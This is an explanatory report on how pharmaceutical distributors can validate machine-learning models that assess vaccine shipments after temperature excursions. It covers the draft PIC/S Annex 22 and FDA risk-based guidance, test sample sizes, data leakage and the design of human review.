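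The minimum is harder to apply when a model is better than staff in one respect and worse in another. Suppose staff have 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and the model has 95% for both. Over the 10,000 shipments in the running example, the model would catch 5 more compromised shipments and raise 396 more false alarms. Under a strict reading of the draft, the model would be rejected for its lower specificity. Some distributors would accept the extra false alarms for a vaccine that is easy to replace, but the draft has no rule for weighing sensitivity against specificity.

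### Test data that match the work

The test data should cover the whole intended use, including every subgroup. PIC/S also calls for a process that gives a "very high degree of correctness" in the labels (the recorded right answers). It names laboratory tests and independent checks by several experts as ways to achieve this. Past release decisions would not meet this standard by themselves, because they record only what staff thought.

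Two less prominent provisions are important for temperature records. A company should fix any pre-processing in advance and explain why it reflects real use. If the test team fills gaps in a logger's record by a different method from the live system, the test doesn't evaluate the system in use. The company should also justify every exclusion. A developer who drops all records with gaps because they are messy may exclude records of power failures, which cause some of the worst excursions.

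### How test answers leak into training

Developers usually divide their data into three parts. They fit the model on the training data, tune it on what they call validation data, and estimate its final performance on test data. The estimate is meaningful only if the test data weren't used to fit or tune the model. Leakage of information from the test data into training makes a model look better than it is.

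With temperature records, test data can leak into training even if nobody opens the test file. A developer might cut each five-day record into five one-day pieces, label every piece with the shipment's final condition, and randomly assign 80% of all pieces to training and 20% to testing. About 99.8% of the test pieces will then have at least one other piece from the same shipment in the training data. The model can learn to identify the shipment by its product, lane and the weather that week, and repeat the label from training.

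Suppose a test contains 59 compromised shipments, and 40 of them also appeared in training. If the model catches all 40 because it was trained on them, and 70% of the other 19, it will score about 90%. The distributor would expect to miss 1 in 10 compromised shipments but would miss about 3 in 10 new ones.

Loggers can cause the same trouble. Distributors reuse them, and one may read 0.4 °C too high. If that logger was used all summer on a lane with a failing refrigeration unit, many of its records will come from compromised shipments, and the model may learn to treat the offset as a sign of damage. If some of the test records came from the same logger, the offset will predict damage in the test too, but it will stop doing so when the logger moves to another lane.

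PIC/S says that physical objects used in the final test should not have been used in training or tuning "unless features are independent", meaning that what the model learns from an object in one record does not carry over to the next. The safest course for a distributor is to keep everything that travelled together on the same side of the split, so that all boxes from one lorry go either to training or to testing. All records from one logger should also stay on the same side. If too many loggers are shared for this to be possible, the distributor can at least test the model on records from loggers that were not in its training data.

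The draft allows a company to collect test data after it has finished training and tuning, or to split them off from its existing data before training starts. Collecting them afterwards is slower but gives a distributor some protection against changes in carriers or weather, because the test cases are more recent than anything the model learned from. If the company splits its existing data, the developers should never have had access to the test part. It should be kept in a protected store that logs every access, with no copies elsewhere.

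Under the rules, anyone who has seen the test data should also not help to train the same model. If a company is too small to arrange this, that person should work only alongside a colleague who has not seen the data. Many wholesalers would need this exception if one analyst does all their data work. Buying the model from a vendor makes separation easier, because the distributor can test it on shipment data that the vendor never receives. The distributor still has to obtain and review the vendor's documentation.

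Companies should also record how many times they have used the test data, because each attempt is another chance to pass by luck. If a test rejects inadequate models 95% of the time, and a team tries ten inadequate versions whose errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Versions of one model tend to make similar errors, so the real figure would be lower. However, a developer who adjusts the model after each failure is gradually fitting it to the test.

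### Running the test

Before the test starts, the company approves a plan with the metrics, criteria, steps and method of calculation. PIC/S expects the company to investigate and justify any departure from the plan, any failed criterion and any test case it leaves unused. This prevents the common practice of seeing three misses, deciding that two of the shipments were unusual and reporting only one.

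The test should also show which inputs led to each result. The draft mentions SHAP, a method that shows reviewers how much each input raised or lowered the estimated risk. If a box sat at −3 °C for four hours, the minimum temperature should account for most of the flag. If the carrier's name accounts for it instead, the model may have learned from one carrier's unusually poor results in a single year. Reviewing the inputs is part of approving the test results, so a model could meet its sensitivity target and still not be approved.

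Such a review can expose an input that should not affect the verdict, but it may not reveal that a model uses the right input wrongly, for example by treating a brief freeze as harmless. Finding that error requires a test case that includes a brief freeze.

Many models also give each prediction a confidence score. PIC/S would have the company record these scores during testing and consider having the model return "undecided" when confidence is very low. For the excursion model, this could mean releasing a shipment if its estimated probability of being compromised is below 1%, rejecting it if the probability is above 90%, and sending everything in between to a person.

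The effect on the running example depends on which shipments the model leaves undecided. Suppose it leaves 300 of the 10,000 undecided. Of these, 10 are compromised, including 4 of the 5 it would have missed, and 190 would have been false alarms.

| | Without "undecided" | With "undecided" |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised shipments flagged | 95 | 89 |
| Compromised shipments passed | 5 | 1 |
| Compromised shipments left to a person | 0 | 10 |
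| Sound shipments flagged | 495 | 305 |
| Sound shipments left to a person | 0 | 290 |

The misses fall from 5 to 1 if the person judges the other 10 correctly. But the new option makes it easier to report a flattering figure. The model's sensitivity is 98.9% for the compromised shipments it decided, although it flagged only 89 of all 100. A model could reach almost any sensitivity by declining every difficult case, so the acceptance criteria should include a maximum share of undecided results.

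The threshold is also only as good as the scores it is applied to. These should be calibrated, so that about one in ten shipments with a score of 10% turns out to be compromised. The test can check calibration, but only for conditions like those in the test data. A model with no July heatwaves in its training data may still make a confident prediction during one, so the software needs a separate check that each shipment is within the approved range of inputs.

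A distributor can realistically meet these demands for a small model built on temperature records. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, argues that large language models are poorly suited to them. Nobody outside the developer knows what text such a model was trained on, so a company cannot prove that its test cases are new to the model. The model's explanations come after its answers, and its probabilities do not measure whether a statement is true.

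### Changes after approval

Once the model has passed, the company puts it under change control, along with the surrounding software and the process it supports. Under PIC/S, change control also covers the physical objects that the model uses as input, and a company that decides against a retest has to justify the decision. A distributor would have to assess a new logger type, thicker insulation or a different carrier. The company also needs a way to detect unauthorised changes to the model itself, which is simple for a frozen model because software can compare the file in use with the approved one.

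This could have prevented the error in the earlier example, where a carrier left boxes at a depot for three hours, but only if the quality staff had heard about the depot. A purchasing manager who signs the new contract may not know that a temperature model depends on the route. Changes that nobody announces, such as a driver's new habit or a hotter summer, do not go through change control. The draft therefore also provides for monitoring inputs and performance.

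### How many compromised shipments a test needs

PIC/S wants test data, including each subgroup, large enough to give "adequate statistical confidence", without a figure. A common choice is 95% confidence. If a model's true sensitivity is 95%, it catches one compromised shipment with probability 0.95, and n independent ones in a row with probability 0.95ⁿ. A distributor that accepts no misses needs n large enough to make this probability 5% or less:

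n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.95) = 58.4, so 59 compromised shipments.

If the model catches all 59 compromised shipments, the distributor can be 95% confident that the model's sensitivity is at least 95%. To show a sensitivity of at least 99% with the same confidence, the model would have to catch all of 299 compromised shipments. At a prevalence of 1%, a distributor would have to collect about 5,900 shipments to find 59 compromised ones, and about 29,900 to find 299. The distributor in the running example would need roughly seven months for the lower target and three years for the higher one.

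Those figures assume that somebody establishes the condition of every shipment, including the ones that look normal.

A test that allows no misses is also hard to pass. A model with a true sensitivity of exactly 95%, like the one in the running example, would pass only about 5% of the time, and even one with 99% sensitivity would fail nearly half the time. The distributor can allow a few misses if it tests more cases, as the table shows for a target of 95% sensitivity at 95% confidence.

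| Misses allowed | Compromised shipments needed | Total shipments at 1% prevalence | Chance that a model with 99% sensitivity passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 5,900 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 9,300 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 12,400 | 87% |
| 4 | 181 | 18,100 | 96% |

The distributor has to choose a row before the test. If it plans for 59 cases, sees one miss and then extends the test to 93, it gives the model a second chance to pass, which lowers the confidence level below 95%.

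Testing subgroups separately requires more shipments. For six lanes at the lower target, a distributor needs 6 × 59 = 354 compromised shipments, or about 35,400 shipments in all if every lane has the same prevalence. Even a model with 99% sensitivity on every lane would have only a 3% chance of passing all six tests without a miss. To avoid rejecting nearly every model this good, the distributor would have to allow some misses, which requires even more compromised shipments to meet the same target.

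The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. If one refrigeration unit fails and ruins 59 boxes in the same lorry, the boxes have nearly the same temperature history, so the model will probably get all of them right or all of them wrong. Together they provide little more evidence than one case.

### Where the bad cases could come from

Distributors may object that they don't have this many compromised shipments. A wholesaler that sends out 1,000 refrigerated shipments a year, with 1% compromised, would need about six years to collect 59 and about thirty to collect 299. By then it would have changed its carriers, packaging and loggers several times. The better a distributor's cold chain, the fewer failures it has for testing a model. Distributors could pool cases with other wholesalers, but they would then have to show that those wholesalers' boxes and routes resemble their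 own.

Supporters of testing can reply that a distributor doesn't need to wait for accidents, because it can damage the product on purpose. It can put packed boxes in a climate chamber, a cabinet or room that follows a programmed temperature. One run might hold a box at −5 °C for three hours, and another might keep it at 25 °C for a day. A laboratory then tests the vials. With 59 suitable runs, the distributor could have the cases it needs in weeks, with more reliable labels than its archive could provide.

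It is less certain that inspectors would accept such cases. The draft discourages "generation of test data or labels" and calls for a full justification of any use of it. Its example is generative AI. A chamber run is quite different, because a real logger records a real box and the laboratory measures real product. The draft names laboratory tests as a way to verify labels, but it does not mention climate chambers, so a distributor that relies on them should write down why its staged excursions resemble the ones on its lanes.

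Chamber runs may not resemble real excursions. A chamber warms a box evenly, while on a loading bay the sun may heat one side. More importantly, whoever designs the runs decides how hard the test is. Suppose half of real compromised shipments are badly overheated and half are borderline, and the model catches all of the first kind and 90% of the second. Its true sensitivity is 95%. If every chamber run is a day at 30 °C, the model will get a perfect score, but the distributor will learn nothing about how it handles borderline shipments. A better test would copy temperature profiles from the distributor's own excursion records, including those that staff found hard to judge.

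Potency tests have some error, which causes problems in borderline cases. If the laboratory wrongly labels one sound box as compromised, a model that correctly passes it will fail a validation test that allows no misses. The distributor should therefore repeat the laboratory test on borderline boxes before running the model on them, rather than repeat it only where the model disagrees with the laboratory.

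Chamber cases also do not show how often flags will be right in practice. PIC/S suggests precision, the share of flags that are correct, as one metric, but precision depends on the base rate. The running example's model would have a precision of 95% in a test with equal numbers of compromised and sound boxes, but 16% on real shipments. A distributor can measure sensitivity in the chamber and specificity on ordinary shipments, then calculate precision from these and the base rate on each lane.

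A well-designed test can give good evidence that a model recognises the kinds of damage the testers thought to include. Most distributors cannot prove 99% sensitivity on every lane, even with a chamber, but a smaller test is still worth running. If a model catches all of ten varied compromised shipments on a lane, its sensitivity there is at least 74% with 95% confidence. That is too weak to justify automatic release of a vaccine, but it rules out the worst failures.

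The shortage of cases is much less serious for a model that predicts the temperature inside a box. Every shipment with a logger records the actual temperature, whether or not anything went wrong, so a distributor can have thousands of test cases within a year and compare errors by lane and season. Extreme heat would still be rare in the data. Climate chambers can't help test demand forecasts or order screening, so the distributor has to check forecasts against records of unfilled orders and screening against investigations of suspicious customers.

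## The case for matching the evidence to the risk

Laboratory tests on product are expensive, so a distributor has to choose which models to spend them on. Suppose it has six models, each for a different vaccine, so test cases for one can't be used for another. The first model releases shipments on its own. The other five only rank shipments for staff, who examine every one. The distributor can afford 360 compromised test shipments, most of them made in a climate chamber.

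If each model gets 60 test shipments and misses none, the distributor can be 95% confident that all six have a sensitivity of at least 95%. The five sorting models hardly need that much. The release model needs more, because at 95% sensitivity it would pass 5 compromised shipments a year in the running example. If the release model instead gets 300 test shipments and misses none, the distributor can show a sensitivity of at least 99% for it at the same confidence level. That leaves 12 test shipments for each sorting model, enough to show a sensitivity of at least about 78% if it misses none.

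The argument for matching evidence to risk is that any fixed standard tests harmless models too much and dangerous ones too little, so the evidence required should depend on what the model decides. Over-testing may lead a distributor to give up a useful sorting tool because the test costs more than the tool would save.

The EU distribution guidelines let a documented risk assessment determine how much validation a system needs, but they don't explain how to rate the risk of a predictive model. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) sets out a method for this. Its seven steps lead to a judgement on whether a model is credible, meaning there is enough evidence to trust its performance in a particular use.

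### A draft written mainly for drug applications

FDA published the framework as a draft in January 2025. The agency's overview page, *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, still calls it a draft, and no final version appears to exist as of autumn 2026. Even a final version would only be a recommendation, so companies could use any other approach that satisfies the law. The timing of a final version is hard to predict. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reported that the commissioner and the chief AI officer had both left, although the acting commissioner called AI a top priority.

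The framework applies to models that produce information for regulatory decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It mostly covers evidence that companies submit to FDA, not a wholesaler's daily decisions.

The draft's scope isn't entirely clear. FDA's definition of regulatory decision-making includes what companies do to comply with good manufacturing practice, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) also points out, and the draft addresses firms that hold drugs as well as those that develop them. But FDA does not list distribution among the phases of a drug's life that the draft covers. It also excludes models that only make operations more efficient and don't affect patient safety or drug quality, which probably rules out a demand forecast. A model that releases vaccines clearly affects quality, but a wholesaler would still be applying the framework to it by analogy. FDA's earlier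 discussion paper, *Artificial Intelligence in Drug Manufacturing* (2023), left supply chain management out of its analysis.

### The seven steps

The company first writes down the question the model helps answer. For the excursion model, this could be "Is this shipment still fit to supply?" The company then describes the context of use, FDA's term for intended use. The description covers what the model does, how staff use its output and what other evidence goes into the decision.

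The third step is to rate the model risk, the possibility that the model's output leads to a wrong decision that does harm. FDA combines ratings of model influence and decision consequence, and the risk rises with either. Model influence is how much the output counts compared with the other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious the result of a wrong decision would be, taking into account how likely the harm is.

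The company rates the model's influence and the consequence separately. The consequence depends only on the question, not on how the company uses the model. A human check can therefore lower the influence but not the consequence, because a ruined vaccine is just as bad for the patient no matter who approved it.

FDA illustrates this with two hypothetical cases. In a drug trial, a model alone decides which participants can go home after a dose and which must stay for 24 hours of monitoring, so its influence is high. The drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, so the consequence of a wrong decision is also high, and so is the overall risk. In a factory, an image-analysis system checks the fill level of every vial of an injectable drug. The consequence of an error is high because a wrong volume could lead to medication errors. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample of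 vials from each batch before release, so FDA rates the system's influence as low and the overall risk as medium.

The fourth step is a plan that describes the model, its data, its training and the planned tests. Much of it resembles the draft Annex 22 test sequence, including the separation of test data from training data. FDA also asks for a confidence interval with every performance figure and for a summary of how well the reference method performs. For shipments, that method would usually be the laboratory's potency test. If a person will work with the model, the company should test how well the two perform together.

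The amount of evidence FDA asks for depends on the model's risk rating. It may ask for very little for some low-risk models, while for a high-risk one it may ask for everything on its list and more, with stricter acceptance criteria. FDA gives no figures for either, so a distributor would have to choose and defend its own sensitivity target.

In the fifth and sixth steps, the company carries out the plan and reports the results, including any departures from the plan. The last step is to decide whether the model is adequate for the proposed use. If it is not, the company can collect more data, test more rigorously, add controls or try another kind of model. It can also reduce the model's influence by adding other evidence, or revise or abandon the proposed use.

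Suppose a distributor wants 99% sensitivity for automatic release but has only 59 compromised shipments for the test, enough to show 95% at best. It could reduce the model's influence by also requiring separate software to confirm that each shipment is within the manufacturer's time-out-of-range allowance. If this second check caught 4 of the 5 compromised shipments that the model misses each year, only 1 would get through. But the second check wouldn't help if the logger was touching an ice pack, because both checks would use the same false temperatures.

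### One model, two jobs

The distributor in the running example sends about 40 shipments per working day. It could use the same excursion model in two very different ways.

In the first case, all 40 shipments wait in quarantine while the model ranks them from most to least suspicious. A trained person then checks every temperature record against the stability data, which takes about 6 minutes per record. The ranking helps staff find the bad shipments early and order replacements the same morning. In the second case, the model reads the same 40 records, and the software immediately releases every shipment that the model passes.

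| | Ranking, with every shipment examined | Release with no further check |
|---|---|---|
| Model influence | Low | High |
| Decision consequence | High | High |
| Model risk | Medium | High |
| Usual result of a model error | A bad shipment waits longer for examination | A bad shipment reaches a pharmacy |
| Compromised shipments needed for testing | A few dozen | About 300, more if tested by lane |

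A ranking error does little harm if the arrangement works as described. When the model puts a compromised shipment last instead of first, the person gets to it nearly four hours later, but it is still in quarantine. Most of the evidence should therefore be about the arrangement. The distributor has to show that the software never drops a shipment from the list and that nobody can send out a box before the person has signed for it.

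It also has to show that staff judge the bottom of the list as carefully as the top. It could give them records of shipments whose condition is known, with some of the compromised ones placed near the bottom. It could then compare the results with those for similar records in random order. A few dozen compromised shipments would be enough to reveal a large drop in attention.

With automatic release, nobody can correct a miss, so the distributor needs the much larger test in the table. It also has to test what the software does with records that the model can't judge, such as one with a 12-hour gap, because no person will notice the gap. Once the model is in use, the distributor should send some of the shipments it passes to a laboratory.

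The ratings in the table follow FDA's vial example. For the ranking model, it is safer to define the question broadly, as whether a shipment is fit to supply, because a low rank may make a reviewer less suspicious. A distributor could instead define the question as "In what order should staff examine these shipments?" and argue that the model is low-risk because a wrong answer would at worst cause a delay. FDA's draft has no clear rule against this narrower wording.

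The rating can also go out of date without any change to the software. In a busy December, a manager might tell staff to examine only the top 20 of every 40 shipments. The model then in effect releases the other 20, which moves half of the distributor's stock from the first column of the table to the second.

### Other guidance on proportionate evidence

EMA and FDA endorsed the same approach in the ten joint principles they issued on 14 January 2026. The second principle in EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) calls for "proportionate validation, risk mitigation, and oversight" based on the context of use and the model risk. The eighth calls for an assessment of the complete system, including how people interact with the model. The law firm McGuireWoods notes in *FDA and EMA Provide Guiding Principles for AI in Drug Development* that the principles are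 not formal guidance. They also contain no method for rating risk.

FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) gives more practical detail. FDA issued this guidance in final form on 3 February 2026, replacing a September 2025 version. It is non-binding and applies to software, including machine-learning tools, that medical device manufacturers use in production or quality management. The manufacturer rates the process risk as high if a software failure could foreseeably cause a quality problem that compromises safety. The failure doesn't have to be likely, and FDA gives a power outage as an example.

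In two of FDA's examples, software orders materials and delivers them to the production line. The only difference is who checks the materials before use. The manufacturer rates the risk as intermediate if a qualified person does, and high if the software does. In an example closer to distribution, software that automates the delivery of finished devices is high-risk because a mix-up could send a user the wrong product.

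The amount of documentation required also varies with the risk. According to Hogan Lovells' *FDA finalizes computer software assurance guidance for production and quality system software*, a company needs only enough to show that the software is acceptable for its intended use.

FDA may extend this approach to medicines. Its drug centre plans a supplement on software assurance for AI-based systems in drug manufacturing and clinical investigations (Eglovitch, 2026, *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*). An earlier agenda included guidance on AI and quality in pharmaceutical manufacturing (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA’s CDER agenda includes new guidance on digital health technologies*). The centre does not have to issue either document, and neither document's title mentions distribution.

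The industry also has its own advice, the *GAMP Guide: Artificial Intelligence*, which ISPE, the pharmaceutical engineers' association, published in July 2025. GAMP (Good Automated Manufacturing Practice) is ISPE's long-standing approach to validating computerised systems according to their risk. The guide applies this approach to systems with AI components in regulated pharmaceutical work. It has no legal force, but a company can cite it when explaining its methods to an inspector.

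### Who sets the rating

A company usually makes the first risk rating itself, and a low rating saves it money. Suppose the distributor wants its model to release shipments but asks a person to click "approve" on each one. On paper, the model now only gives advice, so its influence falls and the risk drops from high to medium. The distributor then decides that 95% sensitivity is enough, which reduces the test from 299 compromised shipments to 59. If the person approves everything the model passes, the 5 compromised shipments it misses each year still reach pharmacies, just as they would without review.

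A simple calculation shows how much the review would have to achieve. If s is the model's sensitivity and r is the share of its misses that the reviewer catches, then

share of compromised shipments released = (1 − s) × (1 − r).

With s at 95%, the reviewer has to catch 80% of the model's misses (r = 80%) to bring the share released down to 1%, the same as for a model with 99% sensitivity and no review. The cases the model misses may well be difficult, so a reviewer's accuracy on ordinary shipments is a poor guide to r.

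The distributor could measure r directly by mixing records of compromised shipments that the model had passed into the reviewer's normal work. If the reviewer caught 14 out of 14 such cases, the distributor could be 95% confident that r was at least 80%. This test is much smaller than the one the lower rating avoids, so a company that relies on human review has little reason not to run it.

FDA's vial example also suggests that human review should require more than signing off on the model's output. In that example, the manufacturer measures the volume directly, so a fault in the image system cannot affect the measurement. A reviewer who sees only the model's output adds no new evidence. Working through the temperature record and stability data before seeing that output adds some, although a faulty temperature logger would still distort both the review and the output.

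Defenders of the risk-based approach reply that the company has to write down its reasoning, where inspectors can read it. Under FDA's draft, a company may keep its report instead of submitting it, but must provide it on request, for instance during an inspection. An inspector can then compare the stated arrangement with what staff did. If the file describes a careful examination of 40 shipments a day, but the system log shows 40 approvals in ten minutes, the reviewer spent an average of 15 seconds on each and the low influence rating is wrong. The inspector can also ask how often reviewers overrule the model. *Advancing AI Adoption In Manufacturing Under The Existing FDA & EMA Frameworks* (2026), a webinar notice from Arnold & Porter, includes the question of how a company demonstrates that its measures are proportionate to the risk, which suggests that manufacturers should expect such questions.

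This reply is more convincing for drug manufacturers than for distributors. FDA encourages manufacturers to discuss the rating before they start testing, and it can disagree with them. Wholesalers appear to have no comparable procedure, so an inspector might first see the rating after the model had been releasing shipments for a year or more. The EU guidelines do not define how much review makes a model's influence low, so two distributors could rate the same arrangement differently and both have their paperwork in order.

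A distributor can reduce this problem by first rating the model's risk as if nobody reviewed its output. It would lower the rating only after its reviewers caught enough of the planted misses, and raise it again if they started spending much less time on each shipment.

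## The case for having a qualified person approve the output

Under the risk-based approach, a human check can be one reason to ask for less evidence about a model. Others would make that check the main safeguard. The model could still sort, estimate and recommend, but no shipment would leave quarantine until a qualified person had examined the case and signed off on it.

One reason to have a qualified person approve the output is that a person can be held responsible for it. The Responsible Person at an EU wholesaler can lose a job or a reputation over a careless release, which is not true of a model. After a mistake, an inspector can also ask the person what they looked at and why they found it convincing.

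People also know things that are missing from the model's inputs. Suppose a temperature record looks perfect, but the driver has phoned to say that the box burst open and the logger travelled in the cab. The excursion model has no input for the driver's report, and no test on temperature records would reveal that gap. In the earlier depot example, a reviewer who had heard about the new carrier's three-hour stop could have questioned the predictions on the first hot day.

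An experienced reviewer who finds a record odd can also withhold a decision, keep the box in quarantine and ring the manufacturer. A model may assign high confidence to its prediction even when the record is unlike anything in its training data.

Responsibility is the weakest part of the argument for human approval. The threat of blame makes people more careful only about errors they can notice, and nobody can see that a vaccine has lost potency. A reviewer who releases a ruined vaccine may face an investigation, but one who rejects a sound vaccine rarely will, because staff destroy rejected stock without testing it. Reviewers may therefore reject too much, which harms patients when the product is scarce.

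### The Purolea warning letter

The FDA has strongly endorsed human approval, though in a case that had little to do with distribution. *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026) is a warning letter, dated 2 April, to a small Michigan manufacturer of homeopathic products, including some sold for shingles and genital herpes. In October 2025, investigators found insects and filth at the firm, which had released products without testing them for harmful microbes.

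A manufacturer told FDA investigators that it had used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and production records. FDA cited the company because nobody had properly reviewed the documents, but did not object to the use of AI in itself. The agency cited 21 CFR 211.22(c), which makes the quality unit, the part of a company with authority over product quality, responsible for approving or rejecting procedures and specifications.

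The firm had also distributed its products without first validating the manufacturing process. It replied that it didn't know this was required because its AI agent had never mentioned it. A reviewer who only proofread the generated procedures could have missed the omission too. To catch it, the reviewer would have needed to know the law independently of the AI.

The firm had already stopped production. FDA wrote that if the firm resumes production and uses AI for work covered by the manufacturing rules, "any output or recommendations from an AI agent must be reviewed and cleared" by an authorised person in the quality unit.

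The letter is limited evidence of what regulators expect from distributors, because it concerned generated documents rather than predictions about shipments and went to one manufacturer with many other serious failings. The review tasks also differ. A competent reviewer can find what is wrong or missing in a procedure by comparing it with the regulations, but cannot detect a loss of potency by reading the word "pass". There is also more to review, since a small manufacturer might have a few dozen procedures to check, while the distributor in the running example gets 10,000 verdicts a year.

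### How much review is enough

Michael Davis, then acting director of FDA's drug centre, later repeated the demand in broader terms. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026), citing the trade publication Inside Health Policy, quotes him as saying that an expert from the quality unit must clear and authorise any AI output "before it can be acted upon". He added that FDA would treat over-reliance on AI as a violation of the manufacturing rules. His views may carry more weight now that he has the post permanently, as Al-Faruque (2026) reported in September in *FDA names permanent CDER, CBER directors, new deputy commissioner for AI*. But his remarks to the press are not guidance, and they were also about manufacturing.

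Neither the letter nor the remark specifies how thorough the review has to be. The lawyers writing in National Law Review point out that this determines how much labour AI can save. If companies may review less as they gather evidence that a tool is reliable, they have a reason to build and test better tools. Without such a rule, quality staff who could be held responsible for a violation have little reason to review less. The lawyers suggest that FDA might one day set up a voluntary programme to assess such tools, so that each manufacturer would not have to validate them alone.

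Read literally, "any output" would require someone to examine all 10,000 shipments in the running example. At 6 minutes per temperature record, this takes 1,000 hours a year, more than half of a full-time job. A distributor can staff that for vaccines, but it could not have someone examine every line of a demand forecast that covers thousands of products and hundreds of pharmacies. Mistakes in a forecast are also usually easier to correct.

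### Less testing in exchange for a monitored reviewer

Europe's draft Annex 22, which is also for manufacturers, gives a fuller answer than FDA does. If a company has tested a model less because it gives input to a person's decision, clause 3.3 requires the company to include that person's responsibility in the description of the model's intended use. PIC/S also wants the person's training and consistent performance "monitored like any other manual process".

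Clause 10.5 adds that the company should keep records of the review. Depending on how critical the process is and how well the company has tested the model, this may mean "a consistent review and/or test of every output from the model", following a written procedure.

For the excursion model, the description might state that a trained reviewer examines the full temperature record of every shipment, checks how much of the product's time-out-of-range allowance is left, and makes the decision. The company would have to approve this wording before acceptance testing, then show month after month that reviewers work this way.

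Bhandari, the consultant writing in Pharmaceutical Online, calls this a trade and considers the human side harder. In his experience, most teams have much more practice testing software than showing that a person reviews consistently. The trade may also save less money than it seems. A distributor pays for a larger test once, or again after a major change, but pays for 1,000 hours of review every year.

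Less testing can also make the review worse. If a distributor has hardly tested its model on freezing, it can't warn reviewers that the model often passes frozen shipments, so they will check those records no more carefully than any others.

The draft sets no limit on how much testing a company may give up, and no standard for consistent performance. Its wording also applies only where the company has reduced its testing, so a company that tests its model fully and then adds a reviewer seems to have no specific duty to monitor the reviewer, even if it relies on them to catch the remaining errors.

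Human approval can't make every kind of model acceptable. PIC/S would keep generative AI out of critical manufacturing work even if a person checks each answer. FDA made no such exclusion in the Purolea letter, so a manufacturer selling in both markets could find that review is enough in only one of them.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The human oversight rule in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, applies only to systems the law classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, requires the provider to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider can build safeguards into the system or specify measures for the company that uses it.

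Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system safely. The Article also requires that they be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The company using the system must give them the necessary competence, training, authority and support, a duty that *EU AI Act human oversight* traces to Article 26.

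Requiring that a reviewer be aware of over-reliance is less demanding than requiring that they perform well. A vendor could design a clear screen with a warning about over-reliance and a stop button, and the reviewer could still approve every compromised shipment the model passes. Draft Annex 22 is more demanding because the company would have to monitor how consistently the reviewer performs. Article 14 requires two people to confirm a result separately only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd.

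Most distribution models are probably not high-risk. A system can fall into that class in two ways, one of which is through EU product law. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* explains that the AI must be a product covered by certain listed laws, or a safety component of one, and the product must need an independent conformity assessment. The listed laws cover goods such as lifts, toys and pressure equipment, but not medicines. An AI system that prevents dangerous pressure in a cold store's refrigeration plant might therefore qualify, while a model that reads temperature records to judge vaccines would not.

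The other way is through the list of sensitive uses in Annex III. The closest entry is critical infrastructure, which the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* describes as covering safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. It doesn't include the supply of medicines. The Commission treats a system that forecasts electricity demand as out of scope even though electricity supply is listed, so lawmakers would be unlikely to add medicines forecasts if they extended the list.

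A distributor could still come under Annex III if it uses AI to manage its reviewers. The Austrian regulator RTR notes that Annex III includes the management of workers, so an AI system that rates employees' performance may be high-risk. A spreadsheet that counts a reviewer's errors is not AI and would not be affected.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already in use before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

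The same law clarified when a system has a safety function, which is one way to qualify as a safety component. The provider must intend the system to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, so automation or service efficiency alone doesn't count. The European Commission describes a second way, which depends on the harm a malfunction could cause, whatever the provider's purpose. For example, software that times a lift's doors is a safety component even if it is meant only to make the lift efficient, because a malfunction could injure someone. An excursion model might meet either test, since its purpose is to keep ruined vaccines away from patients and its failure could harm them. It remains outside the high-risk category because neither list covers medicines distribution.

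Companies that provide or use AI must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, even when the AI is an ordinary distribution model. The European Parliament and Council softened this duty from an obligation to ensure sufficient literacy, so it gives an inspector little basis for judging whether a particular reviewer is competent.

### Which shipments the person examines

A rule that "a person approves the output" can cover very different arrangements. Suppose a reviewer has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and makes mistakes unrelated to the model's. The table gives average yearly results for the running example, in which 100 of 10,000 shipments are compromised.

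| Arrangement | Compromised shipments released | Sound shipments stopped | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model decides alone | 5 | 495 | None |
| The person decides alone | 10 | 99 | 1,000 hours |
| The person reviews only the flags and has the final say | 14.5 | 5 | 59 hours |
| The person examines every record, and either can stop a shipment | 0.5 | 589 | 1,000 hours |

Reviewing only the shipments that the model flags takes little time and saves nearly all the sound stock, including 490 shipments that would be lost if the model rejected everything it flagged. It is also the usual way to screen orders for controlled drugs. But it protects patients less well than automatic rejection, because the reviewer wrongly clears about 9.5 of the 95 compromised shipments that the model flagged. The reviewer also never sees the 5 that the model passed.

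A distributor could improve this arrangement by requiring a second person, who hasn't seen the first decision, to also approve a flagged shipment before it is released. If the two reviewers' errors were unrelated, the number of compromised shipments released would fall from 14.5 to about 6, and the work would take roughly 50 more hours.

Supporters of human approval have the last row in mind, but its figure of 0.5 is optimistic because people and models tend to find the same borderline cases difficult. If the reviewer caught only half of the model's misses, 2.5 compromised shipments would get through each year. The distributor would also have to refer the 589 sound shipments for further assessment or lose them.

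### What the reviewer needs

The reviewer should see the raw temperature trace, the full series of readings over time, because a summary can hide problems. In the earlier example, a shipment spent 12 hours at −5 °C, yet its mean kinetic temperature was 4.4 °C, which looks harmless. The trace would show the freeze immediately. It might also show an unnaturally straight line where software had filled a gap. The reviewer also needs the handover times, the logger's position and the product's remaining allowance.

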